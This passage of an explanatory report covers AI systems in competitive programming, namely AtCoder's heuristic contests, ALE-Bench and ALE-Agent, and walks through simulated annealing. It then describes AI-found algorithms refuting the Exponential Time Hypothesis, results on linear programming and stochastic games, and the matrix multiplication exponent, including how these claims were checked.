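The comparison holds time equal, but not effort. In the live run, Nvidia's system wrote 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth, for a total of 10,800 across the six problems. If each program took about as many tokens as the same model's answers to the 2025 problems, which averaged 84,000 including the working, the system generated about 900 million tokens. Ficek and colleagues caution against reading the result as a comparison with equal resources.

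The score also depends on the extra computation. With one answer per problem, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points on the 2025 olympiad, far below the gold threshold of 438.3. It passed the threshold after three rounds with the judge's feedback. The credit therefore belongs to the whole system, including the judge, rather than to a single line of reasoning by the model.

But computation alone cannot explain the results. A blind search such as Levin's would need vastly more than 10,800 programs, so the model must already give the right idea a reasonable probability or reach it by correcting earlier attempts. More samples also had a limited effect at the top end. The standard procedure, which writes 1,000 programs per problem instead of 1,800, averaged only about 14 points below the live score, well within the variation between runs. OpenAI's computation at AtCoder is harder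 to assess because The Decoder's account describes the harness as small but doesn't give the amount of computation used.

Human time limits make some of the comparisons look more one-sided than they are. The only contestant to solve E2 did so in the 110th minute, while GPT took 12 minutes, but he had seven problems to work on and each model had one. He solved E1, an easier version of the same game, in the 70th minute and then needed another 39 minutes for E2, which is still about three times as long as GPT took for the whole problem.

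"Unsolved by humans" means only that no contestant found a solution before time ran out. The setter, maroonrk, wrote the AtCoder problems and so knew how to solve C and E before the finalists or OpenAI's system saw them.

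## Optimisation problems with no known best answer

In AtCoder's score-based contests, even the problem setter doesn't know the best possible answer. The tasks resemble delivery routing, crew scheduling and factory planning, where finding the optimum would take too much computation. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) note in *ALE-Bench* that people who keep improving their programs after a contest ends often beat the contest's best score.

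In July 2025, a person narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the world final of these contests. A year later, OpenAI's system won easily.

### Fifty deliveries in two seconds

The AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) is a regular online series with about 1,000 participants per contest. In the sixth contest, AHC006, each program received 1,000 delivery orders, each with a pickup point and a drop-off point on a map. It had to choose 50 orders and plan a route that started and ended at a depot and visited each pickup before its drop-off. Shorter routes scored better. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* uses this task as its example of a problem too large to solve by checking every combination, since choosing 50 orders and arranging their 100 stops gives about 10^228 valid routes.

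In AHC006, contestants submit a program that has two seconds to find a route for each hidden input. They can't adjust the program for an awkward input, so its method must work quickly on many different maps. This requires more than solving a single instance. FunSearch had to find only one cap set of 512 points, so its programs could take minutes and didn't have to work on anything else.

During a contest, AtCoder scores each submission on 50 to 300 hidden inputs. It also provides a program that generates practice inputs. In contests that last a week or two, the final ranking uses a larger set of new inputs, so overfitting to the first set helps less. Contests of about four hours usually keep the original set.

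### How simulated annealing works

A simple program for AHC006 could build a route by repeatedly adding the order that lengthens it least. Many contestants would then improve the route with simulated annealing, a method that makes small random changes and sometimes keeps one that makes the solution worse.

The current solution is called the state. Here it consists of the 50 chosen orders and the sequence of their 100 stops. A small change might move one stop to another place in the sequence, or replace a chosen order with one of the other 950. The program discards any change that puts a drop-off before its pickup.

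If the change doesn't lengthen the route, the program accepts it. If it makes the route longer by an amount Δ, the program accepts it with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a number called the temperature. The program starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

```python
from math import exp
from random import random
from time import perf_counter

def anneal(route, hot, cold, limit):
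    best, start = route, perf_counter()
    while True:
        used = (perf_counter() - start) / limit
        if used >= 1:
            return best
        T = hot * (cold / hot) ** used            # cooling
        new = small_change(route)
        longer = length(new) - length(route)
        if longer <= 0 or random() < exp(-longer / T):
            route = new
            if length(route) < length(best):
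                best = route
```

Accepting a worse route can lead to a better one. Suppose two of the chosen orders are next to each other in a distant corner of the map, and going there adds 600 units to the route. Replacing one of them with an order near the depot makes the route 20 units longer, because the other still requires the trip to the corner. Replacing the second adds another 20 units but saves the 600. A program that accepts only improvements never makes the first replacement, so it misses this saving.

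With a starting temperature of 100, a final temperature of 1 and a limit of two seconds, the chances of accepting a longer route are:

| Time | Temperature | 20 units longer | 100 units longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5 seconds | 32 | 53% | 4% |
| 1 second | 10 | 14% | 0.005% |
| End | 1 | 0.0000002% | practically never |

At first, the program accepts so many bad changes that the route varies widely. Halfway through, it can still escape from the trap in the corner but rarely ruins a good route. By the end, it accepts almost only improvements. If the temperature falls too quickly, the program gets stuck early. If it stays high for too long, the program runs out of time to improve the route.

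The number of changes the program can try also matters. The code above measures the whole route each time, which means computing 101 distances. Moving one stop only removes three distances and adds three new ones, so a program that computes just those six can try many more changes in two seconds.

### Better settings and better representations

A contestant can improve this program by tuning it, for instance by trying other temperatures, adjusting how often it makes each kind of small change, or speeding up the code. They can also look for a better representation of the problem, so that the program searches through different objects.

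*Single Controller Multiple Robots Editorial*, by the contestant nikaj, gives an example of the latter. The task was to cover a grid with robots that share one controller. Annealing works poorly when a small change to the state has large effects. The sequence of commands, the obvious choice of state, has this problem because altering one early command can shift every later position of many robots.

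nikaj's program instead sends every robot along the same zigzag path, so that only the starting positions are left to choose. For each possible starting position, the program works out which cells a robot would cover, trying the path in eight orientations. The task has now become set cover, a standard problem in which one chooses groups that together include every item. Changing one robot's starting position affects only that robot's contribution to the total. A simple form of annealing finds a set of positions that covers the grid, and the program then looks for one that the robots can reach with less travel.

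This solution, which came first in its contest, uses ordinary annealing. It works well because it fixes the path, which excludes most possible answers but makes the remaining ones much easier to search. A second stage then adds other commands to recover some of what the fixed path ruled out.

A program's score doesn't show whether an improvement came from a new algorithm or from surface-level optimisation. Press and colleagues had to look beyond the speed-ups in AlgoTune to find that they came from surface-level optimisation. The distinction is also less clear in practice. Imajuku and colleagues observe that the overall strategy matters enormously in score-based contests, but a program with the right strategy can still do badly because of its constants or slow code.

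### ALE-Bench and its scores in 2025

Imajuku and colleagues at Sakana AI and AtCoder built ALE-Bench (Algorithm Engineering Benchmark) from 40 past AtCoder Heuristic Contest problems. A model gets the problem statement, a timer set to the length of the original contest, and a sandbox that imitates AtCoder's computers. It can test programs, generate new inputs and look at pictures of its solutions before it submits a final program. The benchmark compares that program with the original contestants' results.

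For each problem, the model receives a performance figure, which is calculated from its rank much like an Elo rating and is usually between 0 and 3,500. The researchers first tested 22 models in a one-shot setting, without long refinement. The table shows some of the 2025 results, all from models that are now several generations old.

| | Average performance | Problems at 1,600 or above | Problems at 2,000 or above | Rating |
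|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 585 | 0% | 0% | 936 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 860 | 2.5% | 0% | 1,328 |
| o3, high effort | 1,044 | 5% | 0% | 1,456 |
| Average human contestant | 1,260 | 23.8% | 8.5% | 1,414 |

o3's AtCoder rating was slightly better than the average person's, but its average performance was clearly worse. AtCoder's rating formula gives a lot of weight to a contestant's best results to encourage people to take risks, so a few lucky successes can inflate a model's rating. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AI systems by average performance. o3's performance score reached 1,600 on only two of the 40 problems.

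It also averaged less on long contests (946) than on short ones (1,116), whereas people averaged about 1,250 on both. One would expect a single quick answer to compare badly with a week or two of human work. The models did slightly better in C++ (averaging 668) than in Python (624), perhaps because compiled code can run more steps within the time limit.

The researchers also built ALE-Agent, which prompts a language model with expert advice on standard techniques, including how to design the small changes in simulated annealing and how to compute their effects quickly. The agent also develops several versions of each promising program at once, so that one bad edit doesn't make it abandon the program. The agent resembles the evolutionary systems described earlier, except that people supplied much of the relevant textbook knowledge in advance.

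The models' training data may have included past problems and the winners' explanations. Live contests avoid this, and AtCoder gave ALE-Agent permission to enter them. Sakana AI reports that ALE-Agent came 21st among about 1,000 participants in a May 2025 contest.

### Robots in groups at the 2025 final

The heuristic final of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals took place on 16 July and lasted ten hours, according to AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning (System Test) Editorial* (2025). OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a model.

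In AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, between 10 and 100 robots stand on a 30 by 30 grid, and each has its own destination. Some grids already have walls. Before the first move, the program can add any number of walls and divide the robots into groups. An individual command moves one robot by one cell, and a group command moves every robot in a group one cell in the same direction. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot blocks it.

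The aim is to use as few commands as possible. The program also incurs a penalty of 100 points for each cell between a robot's final position and its destination, so leaving a robot one cell short to save a command is never worthwhile.

On an empty grid, two random cells are about 20 steps apart, so moving 55 robots individually would take about 1,100 commands. One group command can move all 55, but it moves them in the same direction, so the spacing between any two robots stays the same until something blocks one of them. Extra walls are useful because they can hold one robot back while the rest of the group moves on, which changes the formation without any individual commands. But the same wall may later stop a robot that needs to get past.

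The walls, groups and commands all depend on one another, so a contestant has to decide which to settle first and what kind of plan the program should search for. The contestant can't make those decisions by tuning an annealing program. As in nikaj's example, changing an early group command would alter the later positions of every robot in the group.

The final test used 2,000 new inputs. On each one, a program received one billion points multiplied by the lowest objective value any competitor achieved and divided by its own. If the best program brought every robot to its destination in 200 commands and another did so in 250, the second would get 800 million points. A program that was best on every input would get two trillion in total.

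heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) gives the result as about 1.81 trillion points for Przemysław Dębiak, the Polish programmer known as Psyho, and 1.65 trillion for OpenAI's model. Dębiak's score was therefore about 9.5% higher. Dividing by two trillion gives an average ratio of about 0.905 for Dębiak and 0.825 for the model. If those ratios had been the same on every input, his costs would have been about 10% above the best achieved, and the model's about 21% above. Even the winner had evidently missed better solutions that other competitors found for many inputs.

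The model, which heise online describes as comparable to o3, finished second, behind one human finalist and ahead of the rest. That was much better than o3's one-shot scores on ALE-Bench would suggest. OpenAI had adapted the model for the contest and let it work for ten hours, so it's impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the extra time and how much from the model.

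The model worked without human help. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it started strongly, briefly lost the lead and regained it, and that Dębiak overtook it at the end. The standings during the contest came from only 50 test inputs, so small differences between the leaders may have been chance. The final margin came from 2,000 inputs and is a much more reliable comparison of the two programs, but one task is limited evidence of how the model and Dębiak compare as programmers. Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, had also hardly slept, because he had taken part in several contests over three days.

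### How ALE-Agent won AHC058

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent won AHC058, a four-hour online contest with 804 human participants. Sakana AI describes this as the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimisation programming contest.

The program had to plan production over 500 steps by deciding which machines to upgrade and when. Some machines produced apples, others built those machines, and so on up a hierarchy.

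A simplified version shows why the timing matters. An apple machine produces one apple per step. A builder produces one apple machine per step, and each new machine starts work on the next step. With t steps left, an apple machine will produce t apples, while a builder's machines will together produce t(t − 1)/2.

| Steps left | Apples from one apple machine | Apples from one builder |
|---|---|---|
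| 500 | 500 | 124,750 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

A greedy program that counts only the apples it will get on the next step assigns no value to a builder, so it never buys one. ALE-Agent's program handled a related difficulty with a rule called "virtual power", which valued machines that were not yet working as if they already were.

The program built a plan greedily, then improved it with simulated annealing. Ordinary small changes, which replaced one step or swapped two, worked badly when the whole plan favoured the wrong series of machines. Moving one purchase to a better series usually makes the plan worse, because that purchase only helps if the others move too. The two orders in the corner pose the same problem, but here the program may have to move many purchases before the plan improves. If it had to accept ten worsening changes in a row, each with a probability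 of 14%, the chance of accepting all ten would be about one in 350 million.

ALE-Agent's program therefore also used three kinds of large change, which discarded much of the plan and rebuilt it with a greedy method. One such change could switch most of the investment to another series, making it immediately clear whether this improved the plan. According to Sakana AI, these large changes contributed significantly to the final score. The program also simulated plans quickly and looked up precomputed results instead of recalculating them.

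Sakana AI calls the solution a novel algorithm, but comments from two experts, which the company published with its announcement, support a more limited claim. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the task, said he had not anticipated the agent's annealing method and was impressed that the agent had found it. He had expected language models to struggle because a good greedy method required insight from experiments. That insight did not appear in the agent's logs, and he thought people had still done better on the greedy part.

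Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, said the setters had expected contestants to compare many overall plans with a fast, rough method and then refine the best few. ALE-Agent instead made large changes to a plan, a well-known general technique that the human runner-up, yosupo, also used in the same four hours. Iwata attributed the agent's advantage over yosupo to the variety of greedy methods it used to rebuild the plan. He also said that in earlier contests the agent had usually chosen approaches the setters expected, and had ranked highly because it implemented and optimised them well, especially in short contests.

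The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, an average of about 20 per minute. It wrote many programs in parallel, summarised what it had learned from their results, and used the summaries in later prompts. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 for the model calls. It made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place. It then exchanged the lead with yosupo and stayed ahead for about the last 90 minutes.

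Sakana AI has not established which part of the agent's design mattered most. It suspects that the summaries were important, along with the number of calls and the expert advice in the prompts. Comparing their effects would require repeated runs with each part removed in turn, but a live contest allows only one run.

This was also ALE-Agent's first win after many entries. Its rating across all its contests was 2,592, which would have placed it 66th among active contestants. The rating formula favours a contestant's best results, so this figure may overstate the agent's typical performance.

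### OpenAI's win in 2026

The 2026 final ran over two days in July. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists a single problem and an overnight break from 10 pm to 8 am, when contestants could not submit. As in 2025, contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, and the final ranking came from inputs that AtCoder had not used for the provisional standings. AtCoder offered the first-place contestant an extra 600,000 yen for beating OpenAI's system.

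The human competitors were strong. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) profiles twelve people with ratings from 2,904 to 3,332, well above the 2,592 that ALE-Agent had reached in December. The twelve included yosupo; terry_u16, the highest-placed person after Dębiak in 2025; and nikaj, who gave his aspiration as "Not letting AI win." Dębiak was not among them.

The organisers had chosen a problem intended to favour people, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, but OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak, who had followed the contest, wrote that it had "completely demolished human competitors". He told the newsletter that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for this contest and one for the Algorithm Division.

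The win is stronger evidence than ALE-Agent's result in two respects. Every human opponent was a finalist, and the contest was long enough for people to test an idea, abandon it and start again. Imajuku and colleagues had found in 2025 that models were particularly weak at this kind of sustained improvement. But a single final is a small sample, and Dębiak estimated only the size of the lead, which could have come from better tuning or a better representation of the problem.

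His estimate also does not cover how people would do in the longest AHC contests, which last up to two weeks. Human experts would have the extra days he thought they needed in those contests, but an AI system could keep improving its program for just as long.

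## New algorithms for open research problems

Open research problems, unlike contest problems, may have no solution. In October and November 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms for several problems that had been open for decades. The most closely studied of these are two algorithms for 3-SAT.

### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining at most three variables or their negations with "or". For example, the clauses "x or y or not z" and "not x or z" form a formula with three variables. Five of the eight ways to assign true or false to these variables satisfy both clauses.

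In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. To refute it, an algorithm would have to take fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c above zero, so a faster exponential algorithm is not enough. The 1985 method, for example, takes 1.618ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.694n), which shows only that c cannot be larger than about 0.694.

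Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both companies' algorithms:

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that slowly shrinks. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant that the O hides, the factor is:

| Variables, n | log log n / √log n |
|---|---|
| 2^16, or 65,536 | 1 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
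| 2^256 | 0.5 |
| 2^1,024 | 0.31 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 |

Since the factor eventually drops below any c, the hypothesis is false. Both algorithms also do more than is needed to refute it, because they count the satisfying assignments instead of just deciding whether one exists, and they work for clauses of any fixed length.

### Counting as a sum over a network

Anthropic's algorithm first turns the count into a sum over a network. Majdoddin (2026) calls this sum the clique sum in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The network has K nodes, with an edge between every two of them. Each edge carries a string of bits, and each node has a table with one number for every combination of bits on its edges. Each setting of all the bits in the network therefore picks out one entry from each table, and the product of these K entries is that setting's term in the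 sum. The clique sum adds up these terms over all settings.

A formula can be put in this form by dividing its clauses among the nodes and placing each variable on the edge between the two nodes that use it. A variable that more than two nodes use needs extra copies. A node's table holds 1 where the bits satisfy all its clauses and 0 elsewhere. The product is then 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so the sum is the number of satisfying assignments.

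With three nodes, each table has two edges and is therefore a matrix. Suppose that the nodes hold the clauses "z or x", "not x or y" and "not y or not z". Writing 0 for false and 1 for true, the tables are:

```text
A: rows z, columns x     B: rows x, columns y     C: rows y, columns z
        0  1                     1  1                     1  1
        1  1                     0  1                     1  0
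```

The clique sum adds up A[z, x] · B[x, y] · C[y, z] over all values of x, y and z. Summing over x and y is what matrix multiplication does, and it gives the entries of ABC. Since z has to be the same at both ends, only the entries on the diagonal count. Their sum is the trace of the matrix:

```text
ABC =   1  0
        3  1        trace = 1 + 1 = 2
```

The formula indeed has two satisfying assignments. In one, x and y are true and z is false, and in the other all three values are reversed.

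If each edge carries λ bits instead of one, the matrices have N = 2^λ rows and columns. Exhaustive search, which tries every setting, takes N³ products, while Strassen's method multiplies the matrices in about N^2.81 steps. Majdoddin compares methods by the exponent per edge bit, e, where the running time is 2^(eS) and S is the total number of bits on the edges. Exhaustive search has e = 1, and Strassen's method on three nodes has e = 2.81/3, or about 0.94. Refuting the hypothesis requires a method for which e approaches zero as the network grows.

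### Signed sums, merging and repetition

One way to compute a larger clique sum is to merge nodes two at a time, multiplying their tables and summing over the bits they share. The new table has an entry for every combination of bits on the edges leading out of the merged pair, so the tables soon become very large. Whatever the merging order, some intermediate group contains between a third and two thirds of the nodes. That group has at least about 2K²/9 edges to the other nodes, out of about K²/2 edges in all, so its table alone has at least about 2^(4S/9) entries. Merging alone therefore cannot bring e below about 4/9 for large K.

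Anthropic's algorithm gets around this by first loosening the connections. It gives both nodes on an edge their own copy of the string and adds an equality test, which is 1 if the copies agree and 0 if they do not. This leaves the sum unchanged. For two single bits a and b, the test equals

½ · (1 + (−1)^a · (−1)^b)

Each of the two terms in the brackets is some function of a times some function of b, so within one term the bit no longer connects the nodes. Doing this separately for every bit would be useless, because each bit doubles the number of terms, giving 2^S in total. Anthropic's algorithm instead rewrites the tests on a whole set of edges at once, as an exact sum of terms with plus and minus signs. Each term takes little computation if the algorithm merges the nodes in the order that suits that term.

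Majdoddin works out a small case with four nodes at the corners of a square. The algorithm rewrites the two crossing diagonals using the eight-square identity, a formula that turns the product of two sums of eight squares into another such sum. It then merges the nodes by rows or by columns. With the best current bounds for matrix multiplication, this takes about N^3.93 steps, compared with at least N⁴ for any method that only merges tables and N⁶ for exhaustive search.

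Such a small gain becomes important because the algorithm can repeat it. Each merged group acts as a single node in a smaller network of the same kind, to which the algorithm applies the same steps again. Each extra level of repetition squares the number of nodes in the original network and divides e by about √2:

| Nodes, K | log K | e, compared with 16 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.71 |
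| 65,536 | 16 | 0.5 |
| about 4.3 billion | 32 | 0.35 |

Squaring K doubles its logarithm, so e shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time. For a formula with m clauses, the bound is 2^(O(m/√log m)). If a formula has far more clauses than variables, the algorithm first uses sparsification to break it into formulas with fewer clauses, which adds a log log n factor.

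### OpenAI's method with a dial

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. The one in the main text uses interpolation, which *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains with a small example. An appendix proves the faster running time using a different way of computing sums over networks.

For example, the clauses "x or y" and "y or z" together have five satisfying assignments. If they had no variable in common, one could count the assignments for each clause separately and multiply. To separate them, the algorithm replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T) · y + T · z, where the number T sets the proportions of y and z. It also writes each clause as a polynomial that is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, so that the sum that gives the count is still defined when the mixture is neither 0 nor 1.

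At T = 0, the formula is the original one. At T = 1, the second clause becomes "z or z", so the two clauses share no variables. Three of the four settings of x and y satisfy the first clause, and one of the two settings of z satisfies the second, so the total is 3. In general, the total is 5 − 2T. The algorithm can therefore calculate the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1, where the clauses can be handled separately, and extend the line to T = 0, where the total is 5.

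A larger formula gives a polynomial of higher degree, so the algorithm needs more values of T, or more information about the curve at each one. Hard formulas never separate completely, so the algorithm lets the clauses in one part depend on a few summaries of another part, such as how many of its variables are true, and goes through every combination of values the summaries can take. Smaller parts are quicker to count but need more summaries. Slopes also take more work to compute, because the parts separate only at the chosen value of T, not at nearby values. Balancing these trade-offs gives a running time of 2^(O(n (log log n)² / √log n)), which is slightly slower than the algorithm in the appendix but still refutes the hypothesis.

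### Lean checks and shorter human proofs

Both companies had their results checked in Lean. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem, while OpenAI's covers only the slightly slower running time. Either proof is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement matches the one in the paper. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed one. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Szeider also examined OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for the slower running time. Both Lean proofs count the steps of an abstract machine, whereas the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. In early November, Carlos Toledo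 reported further checks that connect these step counts to the papers' running times, though some of the connecting steps were still in prose.

People have since found simpler proofs, which provide a different kind of evidence because they do not depend on either company's Lean files. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions with simpler arguments but slower algorithms. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages, compared with about 60 for OpenAI's. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass say the main ideas of their constructions are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches and to turn sketches into formal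 arguments.

Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are also examining the refutation with Ryan Williams of MIT, whom OpenAI had recruited for the purpose.

### Crossover points

None of these algorithms is usable. The table shows the crossover points Majdoddin calculated, above which each algorithm's proved running time is lower than that of the best older algorithms for the same task.

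| Algorithm | Formulas | As published | With Majdoddin's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic | Any | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |
| OpenAI, appendix | As many clauses as variables | 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses | about 2^370,000 clauses, not proved |

Even the smallest of these, 2^420, is about 10^126, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. The figures for Anthropic's algorithm on arbitrary formulas are estimates, and so are the figures for OpenAI's.

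Other researchers reached different numbers because they asked different questions. Szeider's figure of 2^131071 is the size below which the algorithm in OpenAI's appendix is only exhaustive search. Above that size the algorithm uses a cleverer method, but the proof does not yet guarantee that it is faster. Dias and Lima calculated that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guarantee beats 2ⁿ only when the total number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write down.

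The constant that the O notation hides has an enormous effect here, because the rest of the exponent falls so slowly. Dias and Lima show what happens to the general bound for a few possible constants, this time with natural logarithms:

| Hidden constant | Variables needed to beat 2ⁿ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10^32 |
| 3 | 10^126 |
| 10 | 10^3,517 |

Majdoddin greatly reduced the crossover point through careful engineering, but also proved a limit on how far it can fall. Beating the best older algorithms on arbitrary formulas requires e to be around 1/10,000. If e shrinks like 1/√log K, log K must be around 100 million, so K has about 100 million binary digits. For a broad class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's, e cannot shrink faster than 1/log K, whatever the constants. By Majdoddin's calculation, no algorithm in this class can beat the older ones on arbitrary formulas with fewer than about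 2^6,000 variables. A practical version would need a new idea. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but its constants are so large that it is no closer to being practical.

### Which hardness results survive

Computer scientists had used the hypothesis mainly to show that other problems were hard. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. They typically convert a 3-SAT formula into an instance of another problem, so that a fast algorithm for that problem would also solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. These arguments now start from a false assumption. Their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they need a new justification.

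Brunner and colleagues supply one for many of them by going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In its equivalent form for 3-SAT, the hypothesis is that no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this because they divide the exponent n by roughly √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. They are therefore slower than 2^(n^0.99) on large enough inputs.

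Suppose that a conversion turns a formula of size s into a graph with about s² nodes. An algorithm that handled graphs with L nodes in time 2^(L^0.49) would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^0.98), which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. Most results survive in this way, with a slightly smaller exponent:

| Problem | Running time ruled out by ETH | Running time ruled out by the older hypothesis |
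|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with three colours | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Round trip through every node of a planar graph | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Travelling salesman problem in the plane | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Finding a clique in a k by k grid of nodes | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

Here o(n) means any function that grows more slowly than n as n becomes large. As the last row shows, the older hypothesis cannot detect logarithmic factors, so it no longer distinguishes k log k from k.

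Results based on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost more of their support. That hypothesis, which concerns clauses of any fixed length, implies ETH, so it is also false. Researchers had used it to explain why some problems with quadratic algorithms seemed to have no faster ones. One example is orthogonal vectors, which asks whether a collection of vectors contains two at right angles. The refutation removes that explanation but does not provide a faster algorithm for these problems.

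It also doesn't speed up every NP-hard problem. Converting subset sum or the general travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speedup disappears. According to Fortnow, every problem in NP would have a subexponential algorithm only if 3-SAT could be solved in time 2^(n^(o(1))), which is far beyond these results. Separately, OpenAI's model made modest progress on subset sum. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an algorithm that takes 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with roughly 2^(n/2) for the best earlier ones.

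### Linear programming

On 24 November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For example, a bakery could use a small linear program to find the most profitable mix of loaves it can make with limited flour and oven time.

Algorithms that solve linear programs in polynomial time have existed since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that these algorithms are only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations they may need grows with the number of digits in the data. If the bakery measured its flour to the gram instead of the kilogram, the limit on operations would rise even though the number of variables and constraints stayed the same. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit that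 depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) restates extremal prices, one of the constructions from OpenAI's paper. The algorithm searches for a list of prices that meet a set of hidden limits. It proposes a list and learns whether to raise or lower each price. This feedback has to be right only for the limit that the proposal misses by the most, so the rest may be wrong.

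Suppose the first price must be at least 5 and the second at most 3, but these limits are hidden from the algorithm. If it proposes 0 and 4, it misses the first limit by 5 and the second by 1. The answer for the first price must then be correct, which is to raise it, but the answer for the second may wrongly be to raise it as well. The algorithm isn't told which answer is reliable, but it still finds prices that meet every limit, in time polynomial in the number of prices and in the number of digits in the limits.

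OpenAI's model also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which bears on the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. The textbook simplex method walks along the edges of a high-dimensional polyhedron from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a path of polynomial length always connects any two corners. Because this is false for some polyhedra, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the textbook method run in polynomial time. Huiberts accepts the result because it comes with a Lean certificate, but she expects it to have little practical effect. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model she used. More importantly, practical simplex programs don't follow the textbook method. For example, they change the constraints slightly, and her earlier work showed that versions with such changes run in polynomial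 time.

### Stochastic games

Lu and colleagues study stochastic games in which two players, Max and Min, move a token around a network. Each position belongs to Max, Min or chance, and each move has a payment. Max tries to maximize the average payment over an endless game, and Min tries to minimize it. The problem is to find the best strategy for each player.

In October, OpenAI's model found an algorithm that identifies the positions from which Max can expect an average of at least zero. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, taking 2^(O((log L)²)) steps on an input of L bits. If the constant hidden by the O is 1, an input of 1,024 bits would take 2^100 steps, whereas a cubic algorithm would take 2^30. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the November release includes an algorithm that finds the optimal strategies in polynomial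 time.

Lu and colleagues have already used the extremal prices in their own algorithm. It keeps one strategy for each player and works out what each strategy guarantees. Max's guarantee is a lower limit on the value of the game, and Min's is an upper limit. In games without chance where later payments count for less, each round of improvements at least halves the largest gap between the limits. The algorithm then handles chance positions one at a time and finally extends the result to average payments. With k chance positions and a network of size N, it takes N^(O(2^k)) operations. For fixed k, this is polynomial in N and does not depend on the size of the payments, but the 2^k in the exponent makes the method practical at best for very small k.

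### The matrix multiplication exponent

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply small matrices using one or two fewer multiplications. In October, OpenAI's model worked on how the number of steps grows with matrix size, and found that n by n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices takes 10¹² steps with the school method, about 1.7 × 10¹¹ with Strassen's and 10⁹ with the new one.

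The October result gives an upper limit on the exponent. An OpenAI preprint dated 24 November states that the exponent is exactly 9/4. If so, no algorithm can have a lower exponent, and the work Strassen began in 1969 is complete.

The evidence for the two statements differs. The October result gives an explicit algorithm, and a human expert, Amir Shpilka, has written an exposition of it. Researchers now cite the result in related work such as *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026). The evidence so far for the exact value is OpenAI's preprint. Techkoll's *OpenAI hävdar i ny preprint att matrismultiplikationens exponent är exakt 9/4* (2026), a news report from the following day, does not establish that the exact value has been checked in Lean. The exact value also requires a lower limit, which is a statement about every possible algorithm, so nobody can test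 it by running a program.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

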